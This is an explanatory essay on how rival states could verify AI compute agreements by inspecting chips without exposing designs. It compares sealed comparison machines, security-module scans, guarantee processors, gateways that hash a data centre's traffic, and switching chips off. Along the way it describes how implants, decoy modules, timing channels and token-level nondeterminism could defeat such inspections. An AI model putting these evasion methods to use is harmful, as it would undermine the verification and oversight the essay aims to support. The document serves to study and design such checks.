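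The method from Shen and colleagues protects against cheating, but it can slow down very quickly as designs grow. The basic version took 53 seconds for a multiplier of two 4-bit numbers, 424 seconds for 5-bit numbers and 4,125 seconds for 6-bit numbers. If each extra bit keeps multiplying the time by about ten, 8-bit numbers will take almost five days. Shen and colleagues suggest dividing a large design into modules and proving each one separately. That would suit an AI chip fairly well, since one proof could cover every identical copy of a unit in the file.

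The need for a public specification is harder to avoid. A would lose nothing by publishing what an AES circuit does, because AES is a public standard. But if a circuit moves data around the chip in a clever way, its function may be what A wants to hide. Berrang and colleagues leave open how to write specifications that don't reveal too much.

### From the file to the chip

A proof about a design file does not show what is in the silicon, because A could prove that a clean design has no implants and then have the foundry make a different one. To rule this out, the proof and the barrier must use the same file, which B can check by comparing commitments.

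However, the cryptographic methods examine RTL, netlists or abstract models, whereas the barrier compares the chip with a layout, so A would also have to prove that its layout implements the design in the proof. No one seems to have published a zero-knowledge proof of this for anything close to an AI chip.

The sealed machine is a simpler solution. A could load the RTL and netlist as well as the layout, and the machine could use ordinary software to extract the circuit from the layout and compare it with the netlist. It could also check the RTL, which would take seconds instead of weeks for a circuit like the memory controller. If both sides trust the machine, they hardly need the slower cryptography. Cryptographic proofs are more useful where they can't agree on a machine, or where A refuses to let its RTL leave the building.

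### Trusting the machine

The barrier also contains chips, and their maker could have hidden circuits in them. B may fear a circuit that makes the machine always display "pass", while A may fear one that stores the images and leaks them. Inspecting the barrier's chips would seem to require a second barrier, whose own chips would need inspecting in turn.

The best solution is for A and B to build the barrier from old, simple processors whose designs both sides can read in full. Their features are large enough for an ordinary laboratory to photograph. Because the chips hold no valuable secrets, both sides can destroy as many as they like and keep all the pictures, so they don't need a second barrier. The drawback is that old processors are slow. The Bochum comparison took about four hours for the 28 nm chip, so processors a hundred times slower would need more than two weeks, although the work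 could be split among many of them.

The British and Norwegian teams similarly tried to keep their device simple. They designed it together and wrote two versions of the software to see which was easier to verify. One is in Ada, a programming language that is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler to turn it into machine code. The other is in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the processor runs. The two countries think joint design can build confidence but warn that verifying equipment and then guarding it takes a lot of time and work.

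Random choice can also help. A and B could build ten identical machines, let each side take a few home to dismantle, and use one of the rest. Philippe and colleagues give their inspector a similar right to take home spare detectors. B has to take its machines before the inspection, because A won't let B take away a machine that has held A's layout.

The microscope is harder to replace with something simple. A rigged microscope could send the machine stored pictures of a clean chip instead of real ones. B could guard against this by making a few tiny scratches on the sample, at places it picks at the last moment. It would then check that the machine reports damage there. Pictures of these places would have to count towards the cap.

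B also needs to know about the room and everything that touches the sample. In a 2010 exercise, the British hosts refused for security reasons to explain how a container for warhead parts was built, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether the seals would hold or rule out that the hosts might cause a false reading on the radiation detector. A chip inspection would have the same problem if A treated its sample holders or the laboratory's wiring as secret.

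### Hidden channels

A machine that displays only "pass" or "fail" can still leak information through its timing, power use, heat or radio signals. If it can display the result at any millisecond within an hour, the timing alone can carry about 22 bits. That is far less than a layout file contains, but six inspections could leak a 128-bit key shared by all of A's chips.

A can prevent much of this with simple measures. The machine can run on batteries in a shielded room and, at a time fixed in advance, show its result with a single lamp. A can also replace any shared keys before handing over the samples. Retries and error messages need limits too, because the machine could send a message through a pattern of deliberate failures to start.

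### False references and unexpected implants

A dishonest designer can still defeat the comparison by committing to a file that contains the implant. Arms control experts call the equivalent problem for warheads the initialisation problem. Philippe and colleagues would let the inspector pick a reference warhead from a missile in active service, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Picking a chip from active service doesn't give the same assurance, because A would want the implant to be in the chips that are in use.

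B therefore has to check the design itself. People could read parts of it under strict staffing rules, or B could supply checking programs for the sealed machine. A would have to read these programs first to make sure they didn't leak anything, and would then know what B was looking for. B could reduce this advantage by submitting many programs after A had committed to its file, so that A could no longer change the design to evade them.

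Automatic checks also miss implants that nobody thought to test for. Comparing a chip with a complete reference is safer than searching for known kinds of implant, because it can flag any visible difference. It still misses changes that aren't visible under the microscope, such as altered doping. Similarly, a proof that a circuit matches its specification rules out any change to its outputs, but the circuit could still leak a key through its power use.

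A person looking at the pictures might notice something odd that no program was written to detect, as the teardown analysts did when they found a block of memory by chance in the Kirin 9030. A barrier removes that chance, but the machine could partly restore it by showing people 1,000 unflagged cells chosen at random, which would expose less than 0.07 per cent of the 28 nm chip. This sample might reveal a strange feature repeated all over the chip, but it would almost certainly miss a single altered cell. Keeping spare chips under joint seal would help more, because the two sides could run them through the barrier again when someone invents a better test.

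## What studies of AI agreements propose

A sealed comparison machine could hide A's design from B, but only if both sides trusted the machine. Researchers who study AI agreements have mostly looked for ways to give B less to inspect. They draw on earlier papers, interviews and their own judgement, and have tested very little. No state seems to have inspected a rival's chips under an AI agreement, so the researchers' estimates of cost and readiness are informed guesses.

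Baker and colleagues discuss chip designs in the most detail, in an appendix to their RAND working paper. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and released the paper for comment before formal peer review. Many of the computer security experts said the problem differs from those they usually study. A security engineer can normally trust someone, such as the chip's designer or manufacturer, but here all of them might be working for the same government.

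Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance, and only one relies on features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices that tap the network or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think any one of the six could be enough if states developed it fully, in which case B could keep the agreement without deep chip inspection. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until much more research is done, and they are unsure how well the other three would work.

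### Ways to disclose a design

If B relies on A's chips, it needs to know what their circuits should look like. Baker and colleagues list four options. A can use open-source components, publish its own design, have the chip made by a designer and foundry that B trusts, or disclose the design through a system that keeps it confidential.

Publishing the design would harm A the most, because every competitor could read it, although published technology falls outside US export controls. If A used suppliers that B trusts, A would have to trust them too. The US Defense Department runs a trusted foundry programme for its own needs, but a rival would be unlikely to accept AI chips from such a foundry or to send it a layout. This option makes more sense for small monitoring devices. Confidential disclosure protects A's design, but Baker and colleagues point out that B must already have some other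 reason to trust the equipment, so it has the same circular problem as the sealed machine. Open-source components would harm A the least but cover only part of a chip.

After the disclosure, B would delayer a random sample of chips and compare them with the design. B might also have to inspect some of A's software. A chip runs a small built-in program when it starts, and a malicious version could falsely report that it is genuine. B might therefore have to photograph the memory that holds this program, though Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting only the program's first stage.

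They also worry about speed, since modern chips can have up to 100 layers. B could save time by stripping many copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer, and photographing them all together. This uses far more chips, and it is a weaker check if A altered only some of them. Suppose A altered one chip in ten and the implant shows on a single layer. If each layer's picture comes from a different chip, B has a 10 per cent chance of photographing the implant, even after destroying 100 chips. Photographing every layer of all 100 would almost certainly reveal it but would take 100 times as many pictures.

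### Is the loss smaller than it looks?

Baker and colleagues suggest that B could limit the scan to the chip's security module, which contains the root of trust. This would help A considerably. If the module covered one square millimetre of an 800-square-millimetre die, a microscope working at the Bochum team's pace could photograph one layer of it in about a day and a half, compared with more than three years for the whole die. The pictures would also leave out the arithmetic units.

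But B may have another reason to look at those units. Some checks compare the work A declares with the most its chips could have done. If A understates a chip's speed, it can use the spare capacity for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues say B could estimate the speed by testing the chip against known devices, or scan the circuits to calculate exactly how many operations it can perform per clock cycle. That scan would expose the circuits that a narrower one leaves out. A should therefore insist on performance tests, and B would have to accept some margin of error.

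Another reason they give is that people may come to trust A's product more, especially as AI tools make flaws easier to find. The British reviews of Huawei's equipment did lead the company to fix a serious flaw. But A gains only if B reports what it finds, and A could get much of the same benefit by hiring its own reviewers.

Baker and colleagues also cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the design work behind leading AI chips. This is a weak argument for accepting an inspection, because the publicly known thefts involved particular companies' files, and there is no public evidence that a rival's chip designers have a complete set. Stolen designs also go out of date, while an inspection would cover the chips A is using now.

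### The decoy problem

Scanning only the security module works only if that module controls the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that the module could be a decoy. It might match its approved design and sign every record correctly while a hidden circuit elsewhere started the chip and controlled what went into the records.

To rule this out, B has to follow the module's wires to the circuits that start the processor, load its software and count its work. That adds fairly few connections to the inspection. B also has to show that no other circuit can do the same jobs. This is much harder because a bypass could run almost anywhere on the chip.

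B could test the chip from outside by loading software with an invalid signature and confirming that the chip refuses to run it. This would catch a crude decoy, but not a bypass that waits for a secret signal from A. Scanning only the module therefore gives B fair protection against someone at the factory who tampers with the module, but much less against A's own designers, who can plan a bypass from the start.

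B could also scan a few other areas, chosen at random after A had committed to its layout. A long bypass would probably cross one of them, but a short one might not. Each extra area makes the check slightly stronger but shows B more of the design, so the two sides would have to negotiate how many to scan.

### Open roots of trust

A loses less if the module's design is already public. OpenTitan, a project that Google and the British non-profit lowRISC helped found, publishes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a smaller block for data-centre chips. B's engineers could study either design without learning anything private about A's products.

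However, public code doesn't guarantee that the manufactured chip matches it. OpenTitan's main processor is a version of Ibex, the core in which the German researchers bypassed a permission check by swapping two cells. B would still have to photograph the module in A's chips, and the pictures would show the foundry's cells and dimensions. Some parts, such as the source of random numbers, depend on the manufacturing process and may not be public. The decoy problem also remains, because A's engineers connect the open module to the rest of the chip.

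Baker and colleagues list two unfinished research tasks: developing thoroughly checked open designs and getting them adopted in leading AI chips. In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that chips with new built-in mechanisms would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. They add that companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part.

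Some current Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which uses a root of trust to hide a customer's data and confirm which software is running. Harack and colleagues see this as a possible shortcut, but they note that Nvidia did not design one recent generation's version of the feature to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state that owns the data centre can attempt such attacks.

### A second processor beside the AI chip

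B may not need to examine the AI chip if a simpler chip can monitor it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose a guarantee processor for making verifiable claims about an AI chip's past and future behaviour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version that sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip, so it can count the chip's operations.

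In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say the processor could also save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. The enclosure might destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. They estimate that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

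A would have to disclose the guarantee processor's whole design, but that design need not contain any of A's ideas about AI chips. A would also have to explain the AI chip's connections well enough for B to see that no data could bypass the processor. An implant inside the AI chip could still misreport what was in memory or hide the data for a second task among ordinary inputs.

Research on the idea has received little funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware mechanisms. There seems to be no published trial in which a state's specialists tried to defeat a finished device.

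In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple point out that outside evaluators may ask AI developers to hand over their models, which are their most valuable property. They argue that new mechanisms inside AI chips would make verification possible. Between rivals, such mechanisms could protect the AI developer's secrets but put the chip designer's at greater risk, because the rival has more reason to inspect a chip if the whole check depends on it.

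### Simple monitors on older processes

Harack and colleagues prefer to put new monitoring hardware outside the AI chip, for example in network equipment. Many such devices don't need the newest manufacturing process, so A and B could have an older factory make them under joint supervision. The finished devices would be fairly easy to check, like old processors in a sealed comparison machine. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install these monitors in as little as several months of focused work.

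Some studies of AI agreements suggest that teams from rival states design the monitors together, as American and Soviet specialists did for nuclear inspections. Alternatively, an open project could publish the monitor designs and pay anyone who found an important flaw. Under either approach, the inspected state could keep the design of its AI chips private.

The main drawback is again speed. Harack and colleagues expect the gap between inspectable and modern chips to be widest for AI chips and the equipment that links them. A monitor made on an old process may therefore be too slow for the traffic between AI chips, in which case it would have to check only some of that traffic or sit where less data passes.

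Power meters are simpler still, but they don't show what a chip is working on. To find out, B would have to rerun a sample of A's declared work and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart say this needs computers that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Harack and colleagues are more hopeful and propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together, though they list its design as a subject for further research.

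Scher and Thiergart also suggest a cheaper rule that limits how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that groups exchange when they train a model together. B would have to inspect and watch the cables, but it would not need A's software or chip designs. The rule wouldn't show B what the chips inside each group were doing, so it suits an agreement on large training runs better than an agreement that bans particular uses.

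### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The gateway is meant to work without any processor that both sides trust.

1. A processor overwrites the parts of each data packet where A could hide a message. Some of the new values have to be random, so a device from each side commits to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two.
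2. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it much harder for A to signal through their timing.
3. A processor that B relies on calculates hashes of the data and sends only the hashes to B.
4. A passive splitter, an optical part that divides a beam of light, gives A a copy of whatever goes to B. A recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else has left.
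5. A device that A controls changes the timing of the hashes, in case B's processor is using it to leak secrets. Another splitter lets B check that this device has not altered them.

B can later pick some of the hashes, and A must send the original data behind them to a separate facility for checking. If A misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random picks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misreported record.

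Both sides can inspect a splitter without exposing any secrets, because it contains no circuits. B also has much less reason to open A's AI chips. A false record from an implant can't mislead B if B relies on the gateway's hashes and reruns the work itself. An implant could still help A run undeclared work, but A would struggle to get the results out of the building.

The gateway could still let A smuggle out a large amount of data. AI models don't always give exactly the same answer twice, because small rounding differences can change the output. A could use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and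 A controls all the outputs. Making the calculations exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and the researchers report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software for this that seems to slow its model very little.

Repeating a calculation exactly may reveal something about A's chips. One way to do it is to imitate the chips in software, which requires knowing exactly how their arithmetic units round numbers. Researchers have already modelled this rounding for some of Nvidia's circuits. If A's chip is not on sale, A might have to provide these details, though they would reveal far less than the chip's layout.

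Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of the checking facility to other research. The same principle could apply there, with A and B each bringing a computer to a sealed room, rerunning the same records on both, and releasing a result only if the two computers agreed. The computers would need different designs and suppliers, because a shared flaw could cause the same error in both. As with the sealed machine, B could not take its computer home afterwards. If the results differed, A and B would need a way to find the cause without showing B the data.

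The gateway must also be the only way for data to leave the building, so B must rule out radio signals, messages through the power lines and other hidden channels. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. They had not built a demonstration device when they published, but expected one to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

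### Disagreements about sampling and manufacturing

Baker and colleagues list delayering a random sample of chips as an ambitious but possible way to check hardware. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful. They say no known method can show that two finished chips are identical, so even dozens of clean samples don't prove the remaining chips are clean.

The disagreement is partly about what an implant has to achieve. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and A needs to alter 5,000 of them to hide a training run. A random sample of 60 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If a single altered chip could leak the secrets of a whole group, the same sample would have only a 0.06 per cent chance of including it. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection can be useful against false compliance records, which A would have to produce on many chips,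 but not against a spying implant.

Watching the factory would avoid the need to destroy finished chips, but it would expose the foundry's secrets instead of the chip designer's. Harack and colleagues expect companies and governments to resist, because companies like TSMC and Nvidia keep their lead partly through trade secrets that inspectors might learn. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) that no single technique gives enough protection during design and manufacturing. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most harm. They also propose neutral authorities and ways to share data that protect company secrets. B might therefore apply the strictest checks to a few monitoring chips and lighter ones to A's AI chips.

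If A and B can't agree on any inspection, A can switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires this when other methods can't provide enough assurance. It also requires inspectors or approved monitors to confirm that the chips stay off. Switching the chips off protects the design completely, and no implant can work without power. But A loses the use of the chips, which could harm A more than showing B part of a design.

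### Who would bear the disclosure

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors. Four include mechanisms inside AI chips, and all four of those also include monitoring devices outside the chips. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, so it doesn't show whether chip companies would accept any of the proposals.

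The inspection method determines which companies bear the burden. If the rival delayers whole chips, the designer, its suppliers and the foundry all lose secrets. An open root of trust reduces the designer's loss but still exposes some of the foundry's work. A gateway protects all of them but shifts the burden to the company running the AI models, which has to store its data and let a checking facility process some of it. That company may object as strongly as a chip designer would, especially if it serves the military. None of these studies seems to estimate the losses in money or suggest who should compensate the companies.

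Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden computing capacity to become the hardest part of an agreement to control if smaller data centres become powerful enough for work that would break it. Better microscopes could make B certain about A's declared chips, but that certainty would be of little use if A could do the same work on chips B had never found. A can use this to argue for a narrower inspection, and B can reply by asking for more help in finding undeclared chips.

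| Approach | What the inspector sees | Implants it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the full design and delayering sampled chips | RTL, layout and pictures of every layer | Those in chips outside the sample; altered doping; design-stage implants that readers overlook | Industry has the basic tools, but there seems to be no published check of a whole current AI chip |
| Scanning only the security module | The module, the wires leaving it and the foundry's cells | Anything elsewhere, including a bypass that makes the module a decoy | Faster than a full scan, but untested on a rival's AI chip |
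| Open root of trust | Public code, plus pictures of the finished module | Those outside the module; changes made after the RTL stage, unless B scans the silicon | Designs exist; Baker and colleagues say they need more checking and wider adoption |
| Guarantee processor | Its full design and the AI chip's connections | Those inside the AI chip that don't disturb the monitored data | Less than two years to design and test one version, by Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate |
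| Simple monitors on older processes | The monitor's full design; measurements or hashes from the data centre | Those that hide work in unmonitored traffic or within measurement error | Possibly several months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Gateway with each side's own processors | Hashes, the results of later checks and the building's connections | Those that run hidden work and leak results slowly or by another route | Design and simulation; no hardware demonstration yet |
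| Watching the chip's manufacture | Potentially both the layout and process know-how | Those already in the design; changes the inspectors fail to notice | No accepted way to do this for advanced chips without exposing secrets |
| Switching the chips off | The number of chips and their power supply | None that can act while the power is off | Possible now |
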